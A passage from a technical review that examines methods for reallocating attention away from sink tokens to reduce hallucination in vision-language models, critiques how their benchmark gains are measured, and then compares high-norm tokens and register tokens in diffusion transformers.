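It is surprising that any model still works after EVAS, given what happened when Kang and colleagues applied VAR to all heads. However, EVAS changes only one layer, and the attention map it copies came from a real head processing the same input. VAR without head selection changes nearly every layer and pushes attention weights far outside their range in training.

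### Amplifying selected tokens and quieting text heads

VisFlow, the method in *Not All Tokens and Heads Are Equally Important* (AAAI 2026), changes both individual image tokens and whole heads. Like VAR and EVAS, it needs no training.

The token part adds up the attention each image token receives from the other image tokens, averaged over heads. Tokens with more than half of the highest total count as *sinks*, and other tokens with more than a twentieth of it count as *salient*. From layer 2 onward, VisFlow multiplies the text's attention to salient tokens by a factor k and its attention to sinks by a factor δ, then rescales all the weights to sum to one.

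The part of VisFlow that adjusts attention heads reduces their attention to text. If a head places more than 0.8 of its attention weight on the system prompt, VisFlow cuts that weight by 60% in LLaVA-1.5. In the first eight layers, if a head places more than 0.3 on the question and answer, VisFlow sets that weight to zero.

The factors depend on the benchmark. On POPE, Tang and colleagues set both k and δ to 20, which strengthens the sinks. On CHAIR, they set k to 10 and δ to 0.4, which weakens them. They explain that sinks may hold information about the whole image, which could help with POPE's questions, while captions need finer detail. The next table applies both settings to the five-token head from the VAR example, with A as a salient token and B as an ordinary one. Neither rule for heads applies here.

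| Token | Unmodified | VisFlow on POPE | VisFlow on CHAIR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start token | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Image token S (sink) | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Image token A (salient) | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Image token B | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Question word | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

Unlike VAR, VisFlow changes the balance between ordinary image tokens, so some gain attention while others lose it. It also changes attention much more than VAR does, raising the image's share from 30% to 88% on POPE.

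VisFlow raised LLaVA-1.5's F1 on POPE from 81.5 to 89.6 when the absent objects were chosen at random, and from 73.5 to 84.4 when they were objects that often appear with those in the image. These gains are large, but the unmodified model started unusually low. It averaged 77.2 over the three kinds of question, against 85.9 in Kang and colleagues' tests. VisFlow's average of 87.0 is only half a point above VAR's 86.5 in those tests.

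On CHAIR, the caption rate fell from 20% to 15% and the object rate from 6.8% to 3.8%, while the share of real objects mentioned rose from 59.1% to 63.1%. All these figures are low because Tang and colleagues cut captions off at 64 tokens. Every caption rate in the paper is a whole number, which suggests that they used about 100 captions and that the improvement would be about five captions.

VisFlow's ablations show that much of its gain does not depend on choosing the right tokens. With the cutoff for salient tokens set to zero, the method amplifies attention to the whole image. This alone raised F1 on the hardest POPE questions from 73.5 to 79.4, about 60% of the gain from the best cutoff, which reached 83.1.

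As an equally simple alternative to the head part of the method, Tang and colleagues switched off the four heads that attend most to text in the early layers and changed nothing else. The caption rate also fell to 15%. With the complete method, the object rate was better and the model mentioned more real objects. Leaving the system-prompt heads untouched gave the lowest caption rate, 12%, but the model mentioned fewer real objects than with the complete method.

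Amplifying attention to the whole image can strengthen visual sinks relative to other image tokens, a side effect that selective methods try to avoid. *Visual Attention Never Fades* (2025) measured attention in layer 20 of LLaVA-1.5-7B while the model described 3,000 photographs. Naively increasing attention to the image raised the ratio of the average weight on visual sinks to that on other image tokens. The paper's own method, which boosts selected tokens step by step, kept this ratio near its original level.

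Only the LLaVA-1.5 results provide evidence for the token part of VisFlow. Tang and colleagues also report results for MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl2, but they leave the token part out in those models, which compress the image into fewer tokens.

### Flattening the attention scores

*TokenPenalty* proposes TokenTruth, which changes the attention scores before the softmax in two ways and does not use a list of sinks. First, it multiplies every score by a factor σ, which is 0.9 for LLaVA-1.5. This flattens the weights because the largest scores shrink the most. In the five-token head, the start token's weight would fall from 0.50 to 0.47, and the combined weight of the two ordinary image tokens would rise from 0.20 to 0.22. The visual sink's weight would also rise, from 0.10 to 0.11.

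Second, TokenTruth subtracts a penalty that grows with the distance between two tokens, at a different rate in each head. The stated aim is to counter positional decay, in which attention to the image fades as the text gets longer. But the formula would make this decay worse, because the image comes before the text, so the penalty on it would grow with each new word.

The code printed in the paper instead sets the distance to zero for all earlier tokens, so it penalizes only later tokens, which causal attention hides anyway. While the model processes the prompt, the code includes these later tokens in the softmax and discards their weight afterward, so the remaining weights sum to less than one, as they do when researchers add 1 to the softmax's denominator. While the model generates its answer, there are no later tokens, and only the factor σ has an effect.

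If the results come from this code, TokenTruth mildly flattens attention and lets surplus weight go to the prompt, rather than applying the targeted penalty on irrelevant image tokens that the paper describes. The introduction also mentions a second stage that works on attention heads, but the method section defines only the first.

The reported gains are still substantial in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The caption rate fell from 51.0% to 38.0% in one table and from 48.0% to 39.4% in another. It fell less in newer models, from 25.4% to 23.6% in Qwen2-VL-7B and from 27.2% to 23.0% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. F1 on POPE reached 86.6 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, but the two tables give different starting values (79.3 and 85.4), so the gain could be anywhere from 1.2 to 7.3 points. σ alone seems unlikely to produce so large an effect on captions. Testing σ and the penalty separately would help, but the paper varies only σ, and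 only on general benchmarks.

### Changing attention through training

A model could also learn to attend differently, which would avoid hand-set factors such as 0.6 or 20. *RAR* (Kan, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary training creates the problem because vision-language models learn mostly from text, which leaves many attention weights with almost no gradient. According to the paper, some heads then become *sink heads*, which attend to uninformative background. This change, which the paper calls re-sinking, would explain its observation that a model's middle layers often give better answers than its last ones.

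Kan and colleagues' framework keeps all the heads it identifies as attending to relevant parts of the image. It thins out the sink heads but keeps one shared head to preserve context about the whole image. Keeping that head allows for the possibility that sinks are useful, even though the method is designed to suppress them. The framework adds no parameters, and they seem to apply it during training, since they compare it with ordinary fine-tuning.

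They report that it outperformed fine-tuning across 20 benchmarks, including tests of hallucination, and made the models 10.3% faster. The speedup is an advantage over the other methods, which at best do not slow the model down. However, an average over so many tasks gives little indication of how much hallucination changed.

Other methods train the attention more directly. *LASER* (2026) uses rewards after the main training. One reward encourages the model to maintain the attention it gives the image early in its answer, and another discourages attention from collapsing onto uninformative regions. *LASER* outperformed strong baselines on eight benchmarks. *RAVE* (Leng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adds a small learned bias to the attention on image tokens to correct the balance both between text and image and within the image. Choi and colleagues trained a small network for the same purpose,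 keeping the rest of the model frozen.

### Opposite treatments of sinks

The table compares the five main methods.

| Method | Takes attention from | Sends it to | Layers | Training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VAR | Text sinks and visual sinks | Other image tokens, in proportion to their weights | All but the last | No |
| EVAS | Whatever each head attended to before | The tokens that the most widely spread head attends to | One early layer, usually 2 | No |
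| VisFlow | System prompt, nearby text, less salient image tokens; visual sinks on CHAIR | Salient image tokens; also visual sinks on POPE | Image tokens: from 2; system prompt: all; other text: 0–7 | No |
| TokenTruth | Tokens with the highest scores | All other tokens | No restriction given | No |
| RAR | Heads that attend to background | Heads that attend to relevant parts of the image | Wherever it finds sink heads | Apparently yes |

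By their own descriptions, VAR and RAR weaken sinks, EVAS strengthens them, and VisFlow does one or the other depending on the benchmark. All four report less hallucination. The next table lists the reported results for LLaVA-1.5, where available.

| Method | F1 on POPE | Caption rate on CHAIR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VAR (Kang and colleagues) | 85.9 → 86.5 | 45.0% → 43.2% |
| VAR (rerun in *Shallow Focus, Deep Fixes*) | 85.4 → 86.0 | 51.0% → 52.4% |
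| EVAS | 85.4 → 85.7 | 51.0% → 36.4% |
| VisFlow | 77.2 → 87.0 | 20% → 15% |
| TokenTruth | 79.3 or 85.4 → 86.6 | 51.0% → 38.0% |

The POPE scores differ far more before the intervention than after it, when all the methods score between 85.7 and 87.0. The size of a reported gain therefore depends mostly on the unmodified model's score in that study. The methods differ more on captions, where EVAS and TokenTruth, the two that work without identifying individual sink tokens, have the largest gains.

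VAR and EVAS contradict each other about sinks partly because they use the word differently. VAR takes attention away from a handful of tokens with massive activations, while EVAS spreads attention over dozens of image tokens in layers where those activations are just starting to form. Spreading attention may well reduce the share any single token receives, so EVAS could even weaken sinks in the usual sense.

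VisFlow applies opposite factors to tokens that it selects in the same way. The factor for sinks, δ, also changed between versions of the paper on the same benchmark, POPE. In the first version, from 2025, Tang and colleagues set δ to 0, which removes the text's attention to the sinks completely. In the published version, they set it to 20. Both versions multiply the attention on salient tokens by 20.

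In the five-token head, the share of attention on image tokens other than sinks rises from 0.20 to 0.56 with VAR, to 0.53 with VisFlow's POPE setting and to 0.68 with its CHAIR setting, while the visual sink's share rises in one case and falls in the other two. The increase in attention on the rest of the image could therefore explain the improvements, regardless of the change in the sink. Separating the two effects would require keeping k fixed and varying only δ, and no table in the published VisFlow paper reports that comparison.

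## Does reallocation show that sinks cause hallucination?

Every reallocation method takes attention from some tokens and gives it to others, so a better score doesn't show that the tokens that lost attention had caused the errors. In *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026) tested the two changes separately. They also attribute the errors to a different group of tokens, the ones that come before the image.

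### Attention on system tokens and the bias toward yes

These *system tokens* are the start token and the system instructions. Earlier studies found that they often receive more than 70% of a vision-language model's attention, much of it on text sinks. Chan and colleagues argue that this attention is redundant and leaves too little for the image and the question, so the model defaults to answering yes. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered yes to 95% of their Winoground questions, which ask whether a caption fits an image, even though half of the captions were wrong.

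Their main intervention applies to the last eight of the model's 32 layers. It sets the weight on system tokens to zero and divides that weight between the image and question tokens in proportion to their existing weights. If the weights are 0.70 for the system tokens, 0.20 for the image and 0.10 for the question, they become 0, 0.67 and 0.33, so every remaining weight grows by a factor of 3.3.

On Winoground, the share of yes answers fell to 75% and accuracy rose from 53.4% to 57.9%. On HallusionBench, which includes optical illusions and charts, the share of yes answers fell from 90% to 60% (yes is the correct answer to 42% of the questions) and accuracy rose from 45.6% to 53.3%. Accuracy also rose on three of the other four benchmarks, but on MME it fell from 79.0% to 72.8%.

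Chan and colleagues also removed the attention on system tokens without reallocating it, and accuracy changed by less than one point on all six benchmarks. This suggests that attention on these sinks does little harm by itself. If the system tokens have small value vectors, so that attending to them adds almost nothing, the main intervention differs from deletion only in amplifying the contributions of the image and the question, and the gain would come from that amplification.

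They also moved attention between single groups of tokens. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Transfer in the last eight layers | HallusionBench | NaturalBench | SugarCrepe | Winoground | MME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45.6 | 60.2 | 57.5 | 53.4 | 79.0 |
| System to image | 51.5 | 65.6 | 62.5 | 57.2 | 66.4 |
| System to question | 58.0 | 67.5 | 65.0 | 58.4 | 61.3 |
| Question to image | 47.2 | 62.5 | 59.0 | 54.9 | 78.2 |

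Chan and colleagues found that moving attention to the question helped more than moving it to the image, which is hard to explain if the model's only problem is that it neglects the image. Kang and colleagues found the opposite on POPE, where moving the sinks' attention to text made the answers much worse. But the experiments differ in other ways too. Kang and colleagues changed selected heads in nearly every layer, while Chan and colleagues changed all heads in the last quarter of the network and found that similar transfers in the first half did harm. Chan and colleagues also don't report results for text-only transfer on POPE.

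The effect doesn't carry over well to other models. LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which shares the same language model, improved on five benchmarks, but its accuracy on MME fell from 75.7% to 40.6%, worse than guessing. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, the main intervention gave no consistent gain and worsened its bias toward answering yes on three of five benchmarks, but redirecting attention only to the image or only to the question raised its HallusionBench accuracy by about ten points. In Qwen2-VL-7B, no benchmark improved by more than 0.3 points. Chan and colleagues suggest that training the encoder and language model together may have left Qwen with less attention to reallocate.

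### Seeing better or saying yes less often

If a model answers yes too often, anything that makes it answer no more often will raise its score, even if it gets no better at recognizing what is in the image. On HallusionBench, a program that always answers no would score 57.8%, almost the same as the 58.0% in the best transfer. On Winoground, accuracy on pairs of questions, where both answers must be right, rose from 7.4% to 19.5%, which is still below the 25% expected from random guessing.

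Signal detection theory offers a way to separate the two effects. Its measure d′ compares how often a model says yes when yes is correct (H) with how often it says yes when no is correct (F):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. d′ rises if the model distinguishes the two cases better, but stays about the same if the model only becomes more reluctant to say yes, which lowers both H and F. Chan and colleagues report the accuracies and yes rates needed to calculate H and F for their main intervention.

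| Benchmark | Yes when yes is correct | Yes when no is correct | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HallusionBench | 92.0% → 65.3% | 88.2% → 55.5% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| NaturalBench | 95.9% → 82.7% | 75.5% → 50.7% | 1.05 → 0.93 |
| SugarCrepe | 99.6% → 98.5% | 84.5% → 73.0% | 1.60 → 1.55 |
| Winoground | 98.8% → 83.3% | 92.0% → 67.5% | 0.84 → 0.51 |
| MME | 71.3% → 51.8% | 13.3% → 6.2% | 1.67 → 1.59 |
| BEAF | 91.7% → 80.8% | 20.4% → 7.7% | 2.21 → 2.30 |
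| POPE, hardest questions | 90.1% → 80.6% | 25.7% → 10.4% | 1.94 → 2.12 |

d′ assumes bell curves of equal width and is unreliable when a share is close to 100%, so small differences mean little. Still, it rose slightly on the two benchmarks that test whether an object is present and stayed level or fell on most of the others. Most of the gain in accuracy seems to come from a change in how readily the model answers yes.

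This also gives a simple explanation for the MME result. The unmodified model answered yes to only 42% of MME's questions, when half should be yes, so a push toward no made things worse. Chan and colleagues instead propose that system attention makes the model rely on coarse summaries of its input, which would be good enough for MME's questions about scenes and landmarks but not for small differences between captions. As evidence, they report that image and text hidden states became less similar after the intervention, with average cosine similarity falling from 0.14 to about 0.09. But removing any contribution that all tokens share would make the hidden states less similar, whether or not it was a coarse summary.

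Two of their other results fit the simpler explanation. On NaturalBench questions with answers labeled A and B, the intervention raised accuracy by only 0.4 points, compared with 5.8 on the yes-or-no questions. In another example, LLaVA answered that a photo of a pizza with strawberries showed a normal scene, and after the intervention it answered that the scene wasn't normal. Both answers went on to describe the topping as not typical. Chan and colleagues present these results as evidence that the mechanism is specific to yes-or-no answers, and say captions need separate tests.

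The same calculation works for VAR, because Kang and colleagues report both accuracy and F1 on POPE. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the scores imply that yes answers fell from 92.8% to 90.8% for objects in the image and from 23.3% to 19.0% for absent objects. d′ was 2.19 before VAR and 2.20 after, so a slightly lower tendency to answer yes could account for the whole gain. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, VILA-13B, Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL2-8B, d′ rose by 0.1 to 0.3, which suggests some real improvement. These are estimates from rounded averages, and published yes rates would resolve the uncertainty.

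### What happened to contrastive decoding

Yin, Si and Wang (2025) found this problem in visual contrastive decoding, which adjusts the model's output by comparing it with the output for a distorted image. Their paper, *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, showed that on POPE the method mainly makes the model answer yes more often. On the easiest COCO questions, it raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's share of yes answers from only 39% to 46% and its accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%. On a set where the model already answered yes to 54% of questions, it raised that share to 63% and lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0%.

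They then built sham methods unrelated to improving the model's visual perception. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the question, and another changes the answer to yes whenever the probabilities of yes and no are close. The second sham reached 89.6% on the easiest questions, beating contrastive decoding.

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, added one constant to the model's preference for yes over no on all 9,000 COCO questions. The best constant raised accuracy from 85.5% to 86.9%, more than any of the three contrastive methods they tried. They chose it using the test questions, but because a constant carries no information about any image, the result still shows how much a score can rise through bias alone.

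Replacing the contrastive adjustment with random noise of the same average size and spread gave a caption hallucination rate of 51.4%, compared with 57.2% for visual contrastive decoding. Greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable word, gave 50.0%, while sampling words at random gave 57.4%. Contrastive methods usually also exclude improbable words, which brings sampling closer to greedy decoding and explains most of their advantage over a sampled baseline.

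Neither study tested attention reallocation, so its gains may be more genuine. But on the hardest COCO questions in POPE, the baseline LLaVA-1.5-7B answered yes 43% of the time in Yin and colleagues' tests and 58% of the time in Chan and colleagues' tests, possibly because of the prompt's wording. A method will therefore tend to look good if it pushes answers toward yes in the first setup or toward no in the second.

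### Controls that would isolate the sinks

Kang and colleagues compared sinks with random tokens when they masked tokens, but not when they redistributed attention. A matched test would take the same amount of weight from tokens that aren't sinks and send it to the same image tokens. In the five-token head used earlier to explain VAR, the question word has an attention weight of only 0.20, which is less than VAR's budget of 0.36. VAR and the matched test would therefore both have to move a smaller amount, such as 0.12.

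Even a clear win for VAR in that test wouldn't show that sinks cause errors, because sinks might only be the safest place to take attention from, as the surplus view predicts. A better control would amplify the ordinary image tokens without taking attention from the sinks. In that head, it would raise the two tokens' weights from 0.15 and 0.05 to 0.42 and 0.14, as VAR does, but keep the sinks at 0.60 and let the weights sum to 1.36. If the sinks' value vectors are close to zero, the head's output will be almost the same as with VAR. Equal scores would mean that VAR's benefit comes from amplifying the image tokens, not from reducing attention to the sinks.

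Caption tests need to control for how much the model mentions, because a model can hallucinate less by mentioning fewer objects. *SAVAA* (2026) amplifies attention to the image step by step, with maximum factors from 1.1 to 2.0. In Qwen3-VL-8B, raising the maximum from 1.1 to 2.0 cut the caption hallucination rate from 48.8% to 7.4%, but F1 for objects also fell, from 75.4 to 55.9. Those figures imply that the model went from mentioning about 64% of the real objects to about 39%. A factor of 1.4 gave a more believable improvement, lowering the rate to 39.6% with F1 almost unchanged at 75.0. In InternVL3.5-8B, the rate was about 35% at both ends of the range.

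Researchers should also fix the settings before testing. Kang and colleagues chose a different head threshold ρ for each type of task, arguing that hallucination tasks need more focus on the image and general tasks need a balance between image and text. They tuned on samples of the benchmarks because most have no separate validation set. Both reasons are reasonable, but the task types overlap. MME counts as general and POPE as hallucination, yet both ask whether an object is in the picture. Users' questions don't come labeled by task type, so a single threshold for all benchmarks would be a fairer test.

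Kang and colleagues also give no confidence intervals, and some of their gains are small enough to need them. VAR's improvement in LLaVA-1.5-7B was 1.8 points. With 500 images, the number Bendre and colleagues used for captions, a caption rate of 45% has a 95% interval of about ±4 points. Comparing results with and without VAR on the same images would reduce the noise, but measuring by how much requires an interval for the difference. POPE is more precise because it has thousands of questions, though questions about the same image aren't independent. Bendre and colleagues accounted for this by resampling whole images.

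### Wrong labels and an impossible score

POPE's answer key comes from COCO's object labels, some of which are wrong. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people recheck all 500 COCO images. Of the official "yes" answers, 9.3% were wrong (for example, a scooter counted as a motorcycle) and another 13.8% were ambiguous (for example, a teddy bear counted as a bear). Of the official "no" answers, 1.7% were wrong, such as when the original labelers had missed a person in the background, and 4.3% were ambiguous.

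These errors are large compared with the gains in dispute, and correcting them changes which models rank highest. InternVL2.5-26B had the highest average F1 of 17 models on the old labels but came tenth on the new ones. On the easiest questions, the number of absent objects wrongly reported as present almost doubled for most models under the new labels.

Wrong yes labels are also more common than wrong no labels, so the old key favors models that answer yes too readily. It may therefore understate the gains from VAR and from Chan and colleagues' method, which both reduce yes answers, and overstate those from contrastive decoding. Rescoring saved answers with the corrected key would take little work.

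The MMHal-Bench results have a different problem. With VAR, LLaVA-1.5-7B's average rating is 4.26, but its hallucination rate allows at most 4.20. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2023), which introduced the benchmark, confirms the scoring rule behind that maximum, which is that an answer with a hallucination can be rated no higher than 2. The size of the increase is just as strange, because the average rose from 2.36 while the share of answers with a hallucination fell only from 51.0% to 45.1%. Even if the 5.9% of answers that lost their hallucination had gone from the lowest rating, 0, to the highest, 6, the average would have risen by only 0.35. The other 1.55 points would have to come from higher ratings for answers that were no more truthful than before.

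The jump is also nearly the same in every model. Average scores rose from 2.35–2.45 to 4.09–4.38, even in Qwen2-VL-7B, where the hallucination rate fell by just 0.6 points. This looks more like a change in scoring than an effect of VAR. One possible cause is the version of GPT-4 that rated the answers. Kang and colleagues used the June 2023 version, while the benchmark originally used the March 2023 version. *SHIELD* (2025) rescored its baseline because OpenAI had retired the older version. If Kang and colleagues copied some baseline ratings from earlier work, those ratings wouldn't be comparable with the ones for VAR, but nothing in their paper confirms this. A change of rater also can't explain a score above the ceiling, unless the average and the hallucination rate came from different runs.

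The reported hallucination rate of 45.1% doesn't match a whole number of the benchmark's 96 questions, since 43 hallucinations would give 44.8% and 44 would give 45.8%. The figure could be an average over several runs, but the paper doesn't mention any. With so few questions, the 95% interval for a single rate is about ±10 points, so the drop from 51.0% could easily be noise. *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026) avoids some of these problems by using one fixed version of the rating model and treating unreadable ratings the same way for all methods.

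### Reruns by other groups

In *Shallow Focus, Deep Fixes*, VAR slightly raised the caption rate in LLaVA-1.5. *Look Clearly Before Answering* (2026) also found little or no benefit from a method called VAR, presumably the same one. In LLaVA-1.5, it barely changed the caption rate when captions stopped after 32 tokens (10.8% to 10.6%) and raised it when they stopped after 64 (21.2% to 22.2%). At 64 tokens, the rate also rose in the other two models, by 1.0 and 4.8 points.

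On the perception half of MME, the score falls from 1,288 to 1,258 in the same comparison, whereas Kang and colleagues reported that it rose from 1,496 to 1,514. The different starting scores suggest different decoding or prompts, so this isn't an exact replication. But a method that corrects a general fault in attention should still work under such changes, and VAR so far hasn't done so on captions.

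OPERA, which selects captions that don't rely heavily on one earlier token, has had worse results. It lowered LLaVA-1.5's caption rate in Huang and colleagues' own tests, but in *Rethinking Visual Neglect* (2026) the rate rose from 57.6% to 70.4%, F1 fell from 75.2 to 71.8, and a measure of repetition rose from 1.7 to 66.3. In Shikra, the caption rate fell from 61.0% to 57.4%, but F1 also fell, from 71.8 to 54.1. The repetition suggests that OPERA worked badly with the settings used in that comparison, so the result may reflect OPERA's fragility more than the effect of over-attended tokens.

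Experiments that remove sinks directly are more informative than either set of reruns. If visual sinks caused hallucination, removing them should correct some wrong answers. When Ngnawé and colleagues removed the massive activations from image tokens, almost all POPE answers stayed the same, including the wrong ones. Chen and colleagues found that reducing attention on inert tokens did not improve captions. Together with Chan and colleagues' deletion of system attention, these results make it unlikely that sinks are a major cause of hallucination in the models tested, though long captions have been tested less than yes-or-no answers.

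### Would a model with fewer sinks hallucinate less?

A cleaner test would compare models that differ from the start in how much they rely on sinks. Gated attention is one way to build such models. It multiplies a head's output by a learned number that depends on the input. When that number is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing, so it no longer needs a sink to absorb surplus attention.

Leng and colleagues compared gated and standard attention in a vision-language model built on Mistral-7B, with the same training for both. The gated version scored lower on average across their benchmarks. This is weak evidence against the idea that sinks hold these models back, but it isn't a test of hallucination. The gate was also added during multimodal adaptation, after Mistral had learned its attention patterns without one, so many of its sinks may have survived.

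No published comparison seems to test directly whether sinks cause hallucination. To test this, researchers could pretrain two language models on the same text, one with gates and one without, then attach the same vision encoder and train both on the same images. Before comparing the models, they would have to check that visual sinks receive less attention in the gated one. They could then compare d′ on POPE with corrected labels, and hallucination rates in captions at equal length and recall, over several training runs.

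If the gated model hallucinated just as much, sinks could hardly be an important cause. If it hallucinated less, the gate might have helped in some way other than removing sinks. Researchers could check this by putting sinks back, for instance by copying the text sink's key into a few image tokens, as Zhang, Martin and colleagues did in ordinary models. If sinks were responsible, hallucination should then rise again. Adding sinks this way also works as a test on existing models without new training, provided it leaves the value vectors unchanged and includes a control that copies keys that attract no extra attention.

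## Do diffusion transformers form high-norm tokens?

An image classifier gives one answer per image, so it can lose information about a few background patches. An image generator has to produce every patch, so it is less obvious that it could do the same. Two studies from May 2026 looked for high-norm tokens in diffusion transformers. Wu and colleagues, at Rice University and Apple, found them in the middle layers. But in *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers*, Starodubcev, Sudakov and colleagues (2026), at Yandex, found no notable ones among the image patches of the models they trained. Both teams still found that adding register tokens usually improves the images.

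Both studies measured the norm of whole token vectors. A model can also have large values in the same few channels of every token, but these raise every token's norm, so no single token stands out.

### Three spaces and one score

Most of these experiments use models that generate a 256 × 256 pixel image of a given ImageNet class from a sequence of 256 image tokens. The models differ in what a token represents:

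- **Pixels:** Each token is a square of 16 × 16 pixels with three color values per pixel, or 768 numbers.
- **Compressed latents:** A separate network, the autoencoder, shrinks the image to a 32 × 32 grid with four numbers per cell and can restore it afterward. Each token covers four cells, or 16 numbers.
- **Encoder features:** A pretrained vision encoder such as DINOv2 or SigLIP2 turns the image into tokens, typically of 768 numbers each. The diffusion transformer learns to generate such tokens, and a decoder turns them back into pixels.

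Both teams judge image quality mainly by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues introduced in 2017. A standard image classifier converts thousands of real and generated images into feature vectors. FID compares the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ (how the features vary together) of the two sets:

FID = |μ(real) − μ(generated)|² + trace[Σ(real) + Σ(generated) − 2(Σ(real) Σ(generated))^½]

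With a single feature, FID is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations, and lower is better. If the feature has mean 5.0 and standard deviation 2.0 in real images, and mean 5.6 and standard deviation 1.5 in generated ones, FID is 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61.

FID depends heavily on how long the model trained and how it samples, so scores are comparable only within a study. Small differences can also be noise. Wu and colleagues report an FID of 3.95 in one table and 4.11 in another for what appears to be the same model.

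### High-norm tokens in the middle layers

Wu and colleagues worked mostly with encoder features. In the base-size SigLIP2 encoder, they found severe high-norm tokens in the last few layers, most severe in the second-to-last layer and less so in the final output. The diffusion transformer trained on this output also had high-norm tokens, but in its middle layers, and they were most pronounced when the input contained little noise.

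smallAI's *DSR*, the release of the trained models behind the paper, describes how large the effect is. In blocks 14 to 24 of the 28-block generator, the longest patch vector reaches about 20 times the median length. These tokens sit at the same positions in every sample.

The generator probably forms at least some of its high-norm tokens on its own, although Wu and colleagues suggest that it amplifies anomalies it learned from the encoder. The generator's high-norm tokens appear at fixed positions, whereas the positions of those in vision encoders usually depend on where the plain background is. Cleaning up the encoder also didn't remove the generator's high-norm tokens.

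Wu and colleagues also tested whether the encoder's outliers damage training by dominating the loss. The loss averages the squared error over all tokens, so a token with a very long target vector can dominate it. If 255 tokens have a squared error of 1 and one has a squared error of 100, that one token accounts for 28% of the loss. They excluded from the loss every token whose clean vector was longer than 100, which removed 0.1% of tokens, or about one for every four images. FID worsened from 5.89 to 6.06.

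The result makes it unlikely that a few extreme errors were spoiling the training. It doesn't show that masking does harm, because a difference of 0.17 is about the size of the discrepancy between the two tables. Wu and colleagues take the result as evidence that high-norm tokens are a symptom of lost information about individual patches, which masking the loss can't restore. This explanation is plausible, but the test doesn't establish it. The test also gives little evidence about the high-norm tokens that form inside the generator, because the mask selected tokens by their norm in the encoder's output.

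### No high-norm patches in pixel and latent models

Starodubcev and colleagues trained a plain pixel-space diffusion transformer, pDiT, in three sizes from 131 million to 953 million parameters. Its patch tokens had nearly equal norms at every layer, unlike those in DINOv2, and attention stayed mostly on the main objects instead of concentrating on background patches. Models that generate compressed latents or DINOv2 features had no high-norm patch tokens either.

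Starodubcev and colleagues attribute the absence of high-norm tokens to the loss. Every patch token in a diffusion transformer has to predict its own part of the image, so none is free to become an outlier. Register tokens are outside the loss, and when the researchers added them, a few developed very high norms, though no token had done so before. They conclude that the model benefits from outliers but, without registers, has no tokens available to serve as them.

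High norms in the registers are good evidence that they are useful to the model. But the loss applies only to the final output, so it can't directly prevent a patch from having a high norm in the middle of the network. A patch's norm could grow in block 14 and shrink before the end. The norms of tokens with massive activations in LLaMA2-7B follow a similar pattern, even though those tokens also have to predict a next token.

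Starodubcev and colleagues found such temporary outliers themselves in pretrained text-to-image models. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, Qwen-Image and Z-Image, only text tokens had high norms, which suggests that these tokens act as registers. In FLUX and PixArt-α, some image tokens did too, but they lost their high norms in later layers. PixArt-α had only one such image token, in block 16. The researchers took the disappearance as support for their explanation, but it supports a weaker version, in which the loss forces patches to return to normal before the output but doesn't stop them from becoming outliers earlier. The middle-layer tokens that Wu and colleagues found fit this version well.

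A more direct test would be to train a model with the same few patches exempt from the loss throughout training. If the loss keeps patches from becoming outliers, the exempt patches should develop high norms that last to the final layer. The masking experiment of Wu and colleagues doesn't settle this, because it exempted very few patches, and different ones in different images.

Jamal, Tan and colleagues also report sinks among image tokens in *Diffusion Transformers Use Sink Registers*, which they presented at the XAI4Science workshop in January 2026. According to *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026), they found passive sink registers in FLUX-Schnell, a fast version of FLUX, and PixArt-Σ, the successor to PixArt-α. Starodubcev and colleagues saw high-norm image tokens in the same two model families.

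*Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that the patch in the bottom-left corner was the strongest sink in 3% of FLUX.1's attention heads and among the five strongest in 18%. Like the high-norm tokens in Wu and colleagues' generator, this sink stays in the same position whatever the image shows.

Some diffusion transformers form high-norm tokens, but several have no high-norm image tokens, so the survey by Su and colleagues is too broad in describing sinks in these models as high-norm tokens in general. For models that generate DINOv2 features, Wu and colleagues found that the generator's outliers largely disappeared when they used a version of DINOv2 trained with registers. Starodubcev and colleagues probably used that version too, since they followed the original training setup for such models,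 so the two teams may not disagree about them.

Wu and colleagues show no maps of token norms for models that work on pixels or compressed latents. They infer that these models have a similar problem because registers improve them. But Starodubcev and colleagues found that registers help pixel-space models whose patches have no outliers, so an improvement isn't evidence of outliers.

### How much registers improve the images

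The table gives FID without and with registers in the generator. Starodubcev and colleagues compared two model sizes, "base" and "large", across spaces.

| Space | Wu and colleagues | Starodubcev and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pixels | 30.34 → 23.14 | base 7.39 → 5.30; large 3.52 → 2.69 |
| Compressed latents | 16.05 → 14.47 | base 10.40 → 9.40; large 2.53 → 2.38 |
| SigLIP2 features | 5.89 → 5.33 | not tested |
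| DINOv2 features | 4.11 → 3.92 | base 6.58 → 7.48; large 3.91 → 4.44 |

The starting scores in pixel space differ so much partly because Starodubcev and colleagues used classifier-free guidance, which runs the model with and without the class label and exaggerates the difference between the two outputs. Wu and colleagues apparently didn't, and they seem to have trained for less time. The relative improvements are close in both studies, with registers cutting FID by 24% to 28% in pixel space and by 6% to 10% with compressed latents.

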